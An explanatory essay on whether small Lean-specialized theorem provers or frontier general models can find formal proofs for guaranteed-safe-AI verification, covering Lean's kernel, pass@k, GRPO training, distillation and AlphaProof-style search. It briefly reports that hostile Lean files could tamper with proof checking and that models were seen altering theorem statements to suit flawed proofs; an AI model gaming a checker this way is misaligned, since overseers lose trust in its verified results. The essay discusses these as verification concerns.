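# Small specialized theorem provers and frontier general models in formal proving

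## The question and the terms it needs

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, is especially popular among AI researchers. Language models now write Lean proofs on their own, and these models fall roughly into two groups. Small specialized provers are models trained mainly to write formal proofs. They have up to about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and often fewer than 10 billion. Frontier general models are the leading all-purpose language models, and writing proofs is one of many things they do.

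Some AI safety researchers want a mathematical proof that an AI system, or something it produces, meets a safety requirement before anyone relies on it. The question is whether a weak model can find these proofs or whether the job requires a frontier model. If a checker verifies each proof, it seems not to matter who wrote it, so a weak model that nobody has much reason to fear could do the work, provided it can find the proofs. If the proofs are too hard for weak models, the work falls to frontier models, which are the systems that worried people in the first place.

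### What Lean checks

Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```lean
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by decide
```

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`. The proof follows, here a single tactic. A tactic is a command that carries out a step of a proof. Lean keeps a list of open goals and the facts available for each, and a tactic either closes a goal or replaces it with others that should be easier. The tactic `decide` looks for a procedure that computes whether the claim is true, runs it, and turns the result into a proof. On the claim `1 ≠ 1`, it fails and reports that the claim is false.

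Harder proofs draw on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and proved theorems. For example, AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, proved an inequality from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in two tactics. One uses a Mathlib theorem relating geometric and arithmetic means, and the other applies an automatic procedure for inequalities to what remains. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) includes the full proof.

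Tactics are programs and can have bugs, and a language model choosing tactics can go wrong in many more ways. Neither kind of error should produce a false theorem, because acceptance depends on a separate check of whatever the tactics have built (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *From Solvers to Research*). The kernel does this check. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them.

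An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts as true without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three, which experts regard as harmless. One of them makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Users can add their own axioms, which is risky. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's manual, shows how adding a false axiom yields a one-line proof that 2 = 5. The placeholder `sorry` also closes any goal, and Lean records each use as a special axiom. People use it to mark gaps they mean to fill later, and a benchmark may give a model a statement followed by `sorry` and ask it to supply a real proof instead. A theorem with no `sorry` of its own may rest on another theorem that has one, but the command `#print axioms` traces all such dependencies. NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy* for its L4YAML software rules out both `sorry` and any axiom beyond the standard three, so the software's guarantees rest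 on the kernel.

Acceptance by the kernel establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No prover could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the kernel would accept the proof.

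*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. Lean files can run arbitrary code while they compile, so a hostile file could tamper with the checking or with how Lean reads the theorem. For high-risk cases, Lean's developers recommend a tool named comparator, which builds the proof in a sealed environment, replays it through the kernel outside that environment, and confirms that the proved statement matches a trusted copy. A user must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, comparator with its sandbox, and the person who wrote the trusted copy. Trusting the kernel's code carries some risk, since the Xena post links to an August 2026 postmortem on a bug that had made the kernel unsound. Still, this requires much less trust than relying on the model itself,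 which is why the weak-prover idea is appealing. Frontier models benefit too, since comparator would check their proofs just as strictly.

### What pass@k measures

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may write a correct proof of a theorem on one attempt and a broken proof on another. Rejecting a broken proof in Lean takes little compute, so provers can make many attempts and keep whatever passes. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

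Suppose a model has probability p of proving a certain theorem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 128, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^128, or about 28%, so the model succeeds about 72% of the time. With a single attempt, the same model succeeds only 1% of the time, so a score is hard to interpret without its k.

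(To measure pass@k, researchers usually draw some larger number n of attempts, count the c successes, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that k attempts picked from the n include a success.)

Pass@k rises more slowly on a whole benchmark than on a single problem, because problems differ in difficulty. If a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in half of the benchmark and no chance on the rest, its average for a single attempt is 1%. Its pass@128 is about 46%, and it can never exceed 50%, however many attempts it makes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the general pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The chance of failing any one problem shrinks exponentially as k grows, but on a benchmark with enough very hard problems, the average unsolved share shrinks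 only like k^(−b) for some constant b. If b were 0.5, halving the unsolved share would take four times as many attempts. Real provers show similar diminishing returns. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 undergraduate competition problems, *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 59 solved at k = 64 and 93 at k = 2,048, so 32 times as many attempts solved 34 more problems.

Real attempts are also not independent in the sense that the 72% calculation needs. Separate samples may use separate random numbers, but they all come from the same model weights and share the same tendencies. Thirty failures on a theorem are good evidence that the thirty-first attempt will fail. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) therefore treats repeats of the same Lean error as a sign of persistent failure when estimating how good the next attempt will be.

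Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an open prover with 7 billion parameters, on the 244 competition problems in the miniF2F test set. The model solved 38 with 16 attempts per problem, 42 with 32, and still 42 with 64. When Burton varied the prompt between attempts, mostly by dictating the proof's opening tactic, the totals rose to 55, 58 and 60. Of the net gain of 17 theorems at 16 attempts, 15 were theorems that other 7-billion-parameter provers solved routinely, so the model had been missing easy proofs by repeating itself. I would not attribute the ceiling of 42 to the model alone.

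Burton allowed only short outputs and no search, and Jiang and colleagues list 63.5% for the same model with a much larger search budget. The remedy did not help every prover. Goedel-Prover, trained without reinforcement learning, solved about ten fewer theorems with the dictated openings.

A scaffold is the program around a model that feeds it checker errors, search results and notes from earlier tries, then lets it try again, so that each new attempt depends on earlier ones. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simple scaffold called AxProverBase and tests it with Claude Opus 4.5, a general model from Anthropic, on 100 PutnamBench problems. Extra independent samples from the model alone almost never proved the hardest theorems. Feeding the errors back improved results more than any other component.

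Scaffolds also make the k in pass@k ambiguous, so two scores with the same k may represent very different amounts of work. Requena and colleagues use k to count whole runs, each of which may contain many rounds of repair. In *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics, "Pass@32" can mean 32 successive repair turns within one run. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) uses the clearer name "sequential pass@k" for attempts that build on earlier ones.

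### Four meanings of "small" and "frontier"

The contrast between small and frontier models conflates four properties, which actual systems have in many different combinations: how many parameters a model has, how broad its training was, how much computation it uses on each problem, and whether its developer publishes the weights so that others can run and inspect it.

Goedel-Prover-V2-8B is an open, Lean-specialized model with 8 billion parameters. *MathlibLemma* (2026) tests it with little compute, allowing 16 independent attempts per statement and no feedback. Leanstral 1.5, Mistral AI's open Lean model (*Leanstral 1.5*, 2026), is sparse, meaning it stores 119 billion parameters but uses only about 6 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). AlphaProof's network has only 3 billion parameters, but Hubert and colleagues report results at up to 500 TPU-days per problem (a TPU is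 one of Google's AI chips). AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5 combines a broadly trained model, whose weights Anthropic keeps private, with a scaffold anyone can download.

AlphaProof has the fewest parameters of these systems, but it can use a large amount of computation. On algebra problems from a formalized set of Olympiad questions, its solve rate rose from 44.8% with two TPU-minutes per problem to 72.6% with 500 TPU-days, which included further training on variants of each problem.

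The four properties affect safety differently. Breadth of training matters most to someone who fears that a prover might work against its users, because a model trained on little besides mathematics has little information about the people it might deceive. Open weights also help, because outsiders can examine them. Parameter count is at best a rough proxy for either property. Computation per problem mainly affects cost, so a narrow prover that needs days of computing for each theorem could be trustworthy but impractical.

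### The prover's job in guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. A safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, ideally with a proof that others can check, or otherwise with something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that translates programs from C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain classes of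 security flaw, and the world model describes which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

A prover does part of the verifier's job by finding the proof, which the kernel then checks. Neither supplies the world model or the specification, and if the world model is wrong, even a correct proof guarantees nothing about the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues rely on the difference between finding a proof, which can be very hard, and checking one, for which a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough. They acknowledge that strong guarantees even for fairly simple properties of software now take highly specialized labour, but suggest that an AI system of limited capability could do much of that labour at a near-expert level. This system would learn only mathematics and computer science, and it could act only by adding to a library of formal facts. Whether such a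 limited system would be good enough at finding proofs is an empirical question. If it isn't, the theorem stays unproved and the AI system being verified has no guarantee.

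## How small open provers are trained, and what they take from larger models

Most small open provers are trained in the same basic way. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as fine-tuning on proofs that Lean has accepted, followed by reinforcement learning in which the reward is based on whether Lean accepts the model's proof. Both phases need many theorem statements, and fine-tuning also needs proofs. Larger models supply much of this material, so a prover with 4 or 8 billion parameters may depend a good deal on a model many times its size.

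### From a maths problem to a training example

One source of training material is Mathlib, which has more than 255,000 human-written proofs according to *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026). But most developers want problems like those in the usual benchmarks, and such problems are found mainly in collections of school and competition mathematics written in ordinary language. So a language model first translates each problem into a Lean statement, a step called autoformalization.

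The translations are often wrong. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, had people inspect a sample of unsolved problems from an earlier training set and found that over 80% misstated the original problem. A misstated problem may be false, and then every attempt to prove it is wasted. To train a better translator, they started with 50,000 formal statements that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had written, along with its reasoning. They then trained it in rounds, each time keeping only the translations that Lean could parse and that a language model judged faithful. On 300 competition problems, their translator produced 228 acceptable statements, compared with 161 for the earlier Kimina-Autoformalizer.

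Next, an existing prover attempts each statement and Lean rejects the failures. *Pythagoras-Prover*, which describes a pair of provers with 4 and 32 billion parameters released in June 2026, gives unusually full figures for this step. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B had two attempts at each of 852,641 problems and produced accepted proofs for 239,824, or 28.1%.

Keeping only the successes biases the data towards problems the existing prover can already solve. To use the failures as well, the Pythagoras developers sorted them by error message and had two of Alibaba's open Qwen models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, write simpler problems based on the step that had failed. Lean accepted proofs for 79.2% of these, which added 262,247 examples. Variants of harder competition problems added 338,683 more, bringing the total to a little over 800,000.

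Goedel-Prover-V2 also aimed to produce problems near the edge of the model's ability. When a proof attempt failed, a Lean tactic extracted the subgoals left open, and each became a new problem. Some of these subgoals are false, so the training set also includes their negations. Separately, Qwen3-32B wrote easier versions of problems the prover had failed to solve and harder versions of those it had solved.

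Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to write the accepted proof when given the statement. In most recent provers, the training text also includes reasoning in ordinary language before the Lean code. The developers can then run the improved model on the problems it failed before, add any newly accepted proofs to the training set and fine-tune again. This loop, called expert iteration, lets a prover produce its own training data, but the prover must already be able to solve some of the problems.

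### Reinforcement learning from Lean's verdict

Fine-tuning of this kind uses successful proofs and discards the failures, whereas reinforcement learning uses both. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of G proofs of one theorem, and proof i receives a reward R_i of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. GRPO then compares each proof with the rest of its group:

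A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here mean(R) and std(R) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the proof's advantage. Training makes the tokens in a proof more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model writes eight proofs and Lean accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted proof has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.7, and each rejected proof has about −0.6. If Lean had accepted only one of the eight, its advantage would have been about +2.6. Rare successes therefore get a stronger push. (The effect is weaker in Goedel-Prover-V2's version of GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. There, a lone success among eight would have an advantage of 0.875, and each of two successes 0.75.)

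A second formula limits how far one batch of proofs can change the model. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, use a variant of GRPO that maximizes the average, over all tokens in the group, of

min( r × A_i , clip(r, 0.8, 1.28) × A_i )

where r is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the proof. The function clip returns r itself, or the nearer limit when r lies outside the range. If a token in an accepted proof had a probability of 10%, the objective rewards raising it to 12.8% and no further. In a rejected proof, the incentive to lower it stops at 8%.

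Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it needs no critic. But if all eight proofs of a hard theorem fail, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from that theorem. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, this happens 92% of the time in groups of 8 and 72% of the time in groups of 32. With a 0.1% chance, the model would need about 700 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. Ji and colleagues note that computing costs usually limit groups to between 8 and 32 proofs.

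Theorems that the model always proves or never proves are uninformative, so developers select those it proves only some of the time. The Pythagoras developers sampled eight proofs per problem and kept a problem only if between one and five succeeded. For Goedel-Prover-V2, the success rate had to be above zero and at most 75%, and for Leanabell-Prover-V2 it had to be between 12.5% and 50%. These filters save computation but exclude every problem the model never solves within its sample. Reinforcement learning in this form probably does more to make existing skills reliable than to produce new ones.

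The reward is also coarse on problems of the right difficulty. A proof that fails on its last line gets a reward of zero, the same as nonsense. A proof may run to thousands of tokens, and all of them get the same advantage, so the formula does not distinguish the step that broke the proof from the sound steps around it.

Richer rewards are an obvious remedy but hard to design. Ji and colleagues tried to build one from Lean's detailed error reports and got no benefit. Lin, Zhang and colleagues use a graded reward to train provers to handle problems with several candidate answers. A correctly formatted failure gets 0.1, an accepted proof gets 1, and a proof that works for more than one answer gets 2. A correctly formatted proof that nearly works still gets only 0.1, the same as a hopeless one.

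Ji and colleagues argue that small models suffer most because, with so few attempts per theorem, they seldom produce a useful mixture of successes and failures. They point out that the teams behind two leading open provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, ran reinforcement learning on models with 671 billion and 72 billion parameters, respectively. Smaller versions of both learned from the outputs of larger models, a process called distillation.

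### Plans from a general model

A larger model can help before it has written a single complete proof, by breaking a theorem into parts. In Lean, the command `have` introduces an intermediate claim, here with `sorry` in place of its proof. A plan for one of the easier theorems in Pythagoras's training data might look like this:

```lean
theorem perimeter (a b : ℝ) (ha : a > 0)
    (h1 : b = a + 9) (h2 : a * b = 360) :
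    2 * (a + b) = 78 := by
  have h3 : a * (a + 9) = 360 := by sorry
  have h4 : a = 15 := by sorry
  have h5 : b = 24 := by sorry
  rw [h4, h5]; norm_num
```

Each `sorry` is now a smaller theorem. A prover working on `h4` can assume `h3`, so it only has to solve a quadratic equation.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used this method to create its first reasoning examples. General models at the time were poor at writing full proofs, so the researchers had DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters, discuss a theorem in ordinary language and write a plan with gaps. A 7-billion-parameter prover then worked on the gaps one at a time. When it filled them all, the researchers assembled the complete proof and attached it to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning.

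They kept examples only from theorems that the 7B prover had failed to prove as a whole, so the small prover could prove every step but had not found a full proof by itself. This comparison overstates the plan's benefit a little, since the prover also got separate attempts at each part, but it suggests that planning was a bottleneck for small provers in early 2025. The method produced only a few hundred such examples, which were enough to start the next stage.

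In that stage, the researchers fine-tuned a full-size 671B model on the reasoning examples and a larger set of proofs from expert iteration. They then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, generating 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems in every round. Early in training, they also penalized proofs that left out steps in the model's own plan, which improved accuracy on complex theorems. Lastly, they trained the final 7B prover on proofs the 671B model had written during reinforcement learning, then applied the same reinforcement learning to it.

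According to Ren and colleagues, Kimina-Prover's developers worked in the opposite direction. They started with complete formal proofs and their informal counterparts, then had general reasoning models write the thinking that could have led from one to the other. General models therefore still supplied the reasoning in the resulting examples. Kimina's small models, which range from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, have "Distill" in their names.

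### Proofs and repairs from larger provers

Once DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was public, other developers could skip the planning stage and train on its proofs. To start Goedel-Prover-V2, Lin and colleagues ran the 7B and 671B versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on a large set of statements, then fine-tuned two general open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on the accepted proofs.

The Goedel team also trained its prover to correct its own mistakes, using examples that each contain a failed proof, Lean's error messages, and a successful revision. Partly trained Goedel models wrote some of these examples, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, running on 144 Nvidia H100 chips, wrote others. In the final reinforcement learning stage, the model had to write a new proof for half of the inputs and correct a failed one for the other half.

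General models can provide corrections too. Ji and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite failed proofs from the distilled Kimina and DeepSeek 7B provers, and kept the rewrites that Lean accepted. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, used the same model only to write explanations. They took problems on which a prover had produced both a failed and a successful proof, and had Claude explain how to get from the failed proof to the successful one. All the Lean code in these examples came from the prover.

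The prover then went through expert iteration on its own repairs. A prover's mistakes change as it improves, so a fixed set of corrections would gradually stop matching them.

Goedel-Code-Prover-8B, released in March 2026 to prove programs correct, relied on general models in training more than any of the provers above. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-3-Flash to generate 281,000 examples of splitting a goal into lemmas and 151,000 examples of proving lemmas. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these examples. During reinforcement learning, the small model tried each lemma first, and a frontier model took over if all its attempts failed. Successful proofs from either model went back into the training data.

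Because of the difficulty with yes/no verdicts, the researchers reward each split of a goal with a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much simpler the lemmas are than the original goal. The reward is zero if the lemmas don't imply the goal, or if random testing finds that one of them is false. The researchers had no comparable measure for proving the lemmas, so they dropped reinforcement learning for that part and continued to fine-tune on successful proofs.

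One reason the paper gives for relying so heavily on frontier models is that a small model pretrained on ordinary text has seen little that would help it plan a proof that a program meets its specification. Mathematical writing is full of informal arguments about why theorems hold, but almost nobody writes out such arguments for programs in ordinary language. If this is right, provers for software may need larger teacher models for longer than provers for competition mathematics do. This matters for guaranteed safe AI because many of the proofs it requires are about programs.

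### Training without a larger teacher

Pythagoras-Prover shows that developers can build a large corpus of verified examples mostly with medium-sized open models. It reports that its 800,000 examples came mainly from models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, plus one with 235 billion, though Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which wrote the proofs, is slightly over 30 billion. No proprietary model was used directly to make the corpus.

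After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the developers switched to self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Qwen3.6-27B wrote five kinds of variant of each verified statement: a simpler version, a more general version, a related lemma, an isolated step of the proof, and a restatement in another form. The 4B and 32B Pythagoras models then each wrote one proof for every variant in their own set.

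Checking all these proofs in Lean would have taken too much computing, so the developers kept any proof that referred to the right statement, whether or not it was valid. Together with verified proofs from reinforcement learning, this gave about 2 million examples. When they ran a random sample of 2,000 through Lean, 87.8% passed, which suggests that the full set included roughly 240,000 broken examples. They checked each statement along with its proof because they had seen models learn to alter a statement to suit a flawed proof.

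The models improved despite the errors. The developers did not train a second model on a fully verified version of the same data, so nobody knows how much the errors hurt performance. They had each model learn from its own proofs because training was unstable when the 32B model wrote proofs for the 4B model.

This result shows that proofs from a stronger model are not automatically better training material for a weaker one. The developers report no scores for the failed version, so the size of the problem is unclear. Small provers have also learned from much larger models. DeepSeek's 7B prover learned from a model almost a hundred times its size, and Pythagoras-4B's first round of fine-tuning used proofs written by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. Those proofs had all passed Lean and came in order of difficulty, while the later ones were unverified. That difference might explain the instability, but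 this is a guess.

Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof, released in October 2026, from random parameters, whereas the systems above start from general language models that others had trained at great expense. They first trained the network on 10 billion tokens of text related to mathematics and code, then on about 258,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib. Next, they had it search for proofs of 96,967 competition-style statements and trained it on the proofs it found. They released the data, software and weights, so other researchers can rebuild the whole system.

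Mathlib's proofs needed a lot of preparation for this because people write them compactly, often packing several steps into one line. Kripner and Straka wrote software to unpack them into trees, where each branch is a goal the prover can work on separately. They replayed every tree in Lean, and 9.53% of Mathlib's tactic proofs were not converted successfully.

The trees show how far each step is from the end of the proof, which a yes/no verdict does not. NanoProof learns to predict this distance as well as the next tactic, which gives it a rough measure of its progress. Its training also concentrates on theorems near the limit of its ability, with fewer attempts at those it always proves or never proves.

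NanoProof's reinforcement learning took 45 hours on eight GPUs, plus two machines running Lean. Three separate runs ended with scores between 51.2% and 51.6% on the miniF2F validation problems, so the result is repeatable. On the test problems, NanoProof scored 50.8% with 16 attempts, while Goedel-Prover-V2-8B scored 84.6% with 32.

That gap can't be attributed to the lack of a larger teacher's proofs alone, because NanoProof also started without a pretrained language model, used far less computing, and searches for proofs in a different way. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining the base model beneath a typical open prover costs about a thousand times as much as their entire pipeline. NanoProof still relied on another model to some extent, because a language model translated its competition problems into Lean.

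### What each stage added

These studies most often compare a model before and after a stage of training. The gains from reinforcement learning are generally small. It raised Goedel-Code-Prover's success rate on one benchmark by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points, with equal budgets before and after. This result came from a single training run, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish statistical significance.

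Ji and colleagues trained two existing 7B provers on corrections from Claude and with further reinforcement learning. With 128 attempts on miniF2F, the distilled Kimina model gained 3.2 points and DeepSeek's gained 2.0. Some of this gain may have come from the new models' access to Lean's error messages during an attempt, rather than from what they learned. The original models could not get these messages and revise their proofs mid-attempt.

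The Pythagoras developers also call the gains from reinforcement learning modest and offer two explanations, which could both be true. One is that fine-tuning on verified proofs in order of difficulty had left little to improve. The other is that yes/no rewards are too sparse for the model to learn much about rare but valid proofs.

Their figures for self-distillation look much better. With 32 attempts on miniF2F, the 4B model rose from 79.1% after the first fine-tuning to 86.1% at the end, and the 32B model rose from 84.0% to 89.8%. The paper credits these increases to self-distillation, but they also include any effect of reinforcement learning, which took place between the two measurements. The developers give no score from just after reinforcement learning, so the effects of the two stages can't be separated.

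As reinforcement learning of Goedel-Prover-V2 went on, the model's success rate on a single attempt kept rising, but its success rate with 32 attempts levelled off when it wrote proofs without correction. Lin and colleagues noticed that its proofs became less varied late in training, so extra attempts helped less. Burton found the same weakness in DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which kept missing easy theorems because it repeated itself.

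Their remedy was to average the trained model with the model from before that stage. If θ₀ stands for the earlier parameters and θ for the later ones, the merged model uses

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

for some α between 0 and 1. A low α keeps more of the old variety, and a high one keeps more of the new accuracy. Success with many attempts peaked somewhere in between. The averaging costs almost nothing, and Lin and colleagues did it after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

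Reinforcement learning improved self-correction more than it improved writing proofs from scratch. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the fine-tuning data had few good examples of corrections. This fits the general pattern that reinforcement learning helps most where fine-tuning data was scarce.

For NanoProof, Kripner and Straka tried adding a stage of training on 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub, between the general text and the Mathlib proofs, but saw no improvement. They lacked the computing power to test most of their other choices.

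### How far the dependence goes

Pythagoras-4B learned from models that had themselves learned from earlier ones. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B wrote the proofs that Pythagoras first learned from. Goedel's own first proofs came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose first reasoning examples contained plans by DeepSeek-V3. Goedel's translator, which had begun by imitating Claude Sonnet 4, wrote many of Pythagoras's formal statements. Lin, Zhang and colleagues then built their own prover starting from Pythagoras-4B.

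Lean checked the proofs at almost every stage, so a teacher's false proofs were mostly filtered out. But it could not check whether the formal statements matched the original problems. If a translator model gets some type of problem wrong, its errors can pass into every model trained on those statements, even when the attached proofs are valid. Dependence on larger models for statements may therefore be the hardest kind to avoid, and NanoProof has it too.

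Small provers seem to need larger models' proofs mainly to get started. Once a prover can solve a fair share of problems, it can generate more examples by itself and can overtake its teacher. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B outscored DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B on miniF2F with 32 attempts each, although the larger model had supplied many of the smaller model's first proofs. It is less clear whether small provers need larger models for planning. DeepSeek's small prover clearly benefited from a large model's plans in 2025, but by 2026 the Pythagoras developers were getting strong results on competition problems without a frontier planner.

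None of these studies trains the same small model with and without help from a larger one while keeping the number of examples and the computing equal, so they don't show how much difference the help makes. Larger models were involved in making nearly all the strong small provers, but the studies don't establish that this was necessary. Most of the comparisons also rest on one training run and on competition problems, which resemble the training data. They therefore give little indication of how a small prover will handle definitions it has never seen.

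## How AlphaProof and agents built on general models find proofs

Most small open provers write a whole proof and then submit it to Lean, while the strongest systems build a proof in pieces and check each piece as they go. AlphaProof works one tactic at a time, using a fairly small network that Google DeepMind trained for the purpose. Newer systems mostly work one lemma (a smaller theorem that helps prove a larger one) at a time. Some rely entirely on a general model not fine-tuned for Lean.

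### AlphaProof's search

Given the goals that remain in a proof, AlphaProof's network suggests tactics and estimates how promising the position is. Lean runs the suggested tactics. Some fail, and each of the others leads to new goals, for which the network suggests more tactics. This produces a tree of partial proofs, and the search succeeds when one of them has no goals left.

Suppose the theorem is that n² + n is even for every natural number n. One tactic splits it into a goal for even n and a goal for odd n. Another tactic rewrites n² + n as n(n + 1), which leads to a different proof. So the tree contains splits, where every branch must succeed, and choices between tactics, where one success is enough. After a split, AlphaProof starts with the goal that looks hardest, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). If it can't prove that goal, it hasn't wasted time on the easier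 ones.

The search also has to divide its effort between tactics that have gone well so far and tactics it has barely tried. AlphaProof adapts the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which picks the option with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that option, P is the probability the network gave the option at the start, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of tries for all the options, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. For example, suppose c = 1 and two tactics each have P = 0.5. If the first has averaged 0.6 over 20 tries and the second 0.5 over 5, their scores are about 0.72 and 0.92, so the search tries the second tactic next, even though its average is lower.

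AlphaProof trained on far more problems than any small open prover described above. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), it trained first on 300 billion tokens of text, then on 300,000 examples of a proof state and the tactic that came next, and finally through reinforcement learning on 80 million formal statements. To get these statements, DeepMind had a fine-tuned version of its general model Gemini translate about a million problems, each in several different ways. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so a translation error that made a statement false could still produce a useful example.

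On very hard problems, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, which means it keeps training after it receives the problem. It works on many variations of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and learns from the proofs it finds until it can prove the original.

### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof became famous in July 2024 for its results on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

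Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems took up to three days on a problem, and people translated the problems into Lean for them by hand. Several problems also asked for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all pairs of numbers such that…", and the answer has to be in the Lean statement before a proof can begin. According to the Nature paper, as quoted by a reader in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a thread on the Lean forum, DeepMind had the public Gemini 1.5 Pro model, with access to Python, generate hundreds of candidate answers, which included the right one for every problem that needed one.

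A general model therefore helped AlphaProof in two ways, by translating its training problems and by guessing the answers. AlphaProof's network has only 3 billion parameters, but this help and its computing budget keep it from being a simple case of a small prover. Its largest budget is 500 TPU-days per problem, equivalent to running about 170 chips for three days.

AlphaProof is also an awkward example of a weak model that people could inspect and then trust. Test-time training changes the network's parameters for each hard problem, so the network that finds the proof is not the one people inspected. The kernel would still reject a false proof, but someone who wanted a narrow prover because its behaviour was well understood would have to understand a new version for each hard problem.

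### Larger specialized systems

At the 2025 Olympiad, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level with models that wrote their solutions in ordinary language for human judges. Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached the same level with proofs written in Lean.

*Aristotle* (Harmonic, 2025) describes a tactic search much like AlphaProof's, but with a model of more than 200 billion parameters. The search runs inside a second loop, in which a language model writes an informal proof, reorganizes it into a series of lemmas with short proofs, and translates the lemma statements into Lean. The search then tries to prove the lemmas and the theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the language model is told which lemmas were proved and writes new lemmas. Aristotle can also retrain on its own attempts at a problem, as AlphaProof does.

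The informal proofs are often wrong, but the loop can recover from their errors. On one Olympiad problem, the language model confused a sequence that decreases at every step with one that decreases at some step. Aristotle kept the main idea and repaired the logic while writing the Lean proof. The search also includes the negation of each goal, which lets it abandon false lemmas. When Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters of a Lean textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao, Aristotle found four exercises that were false as written and proved all the others it received.

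Seed-Prover 1.5 (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among three models. The first, which started as ByteDance's general model Doubao-Seed-1.6, writes a proof in ordinary language. The second turns that proof into a Lean sketch, with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof. The third tries to prove or disprove the lemmas, and it can run Lean, search Mathlib and execute Python code. It submits one lemma at a time and can use every lemma that Lean has already accepted, so it never has to rewrite the whole proof. If it can't prove a lemma, the three models repeat the process with that lemma as the theorem. If it disproves one, the second model revises the sketch.

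To train the second model, ByteDance needed to judge whether a sketch's lemmas were useful, which Lean cannot do. Lean can confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem, but a lemma that merely restates the theorem would also pass this test. ByteDance therefore had a language model rate each sketch, partly on how much easier the lemmas were than the theorem. A sketch earned a reward of 1 if it had at least three lemmas, Lean accepted its structure, and its rating was at least 0.7. All other sketches earned −1, including any with a false lemma.

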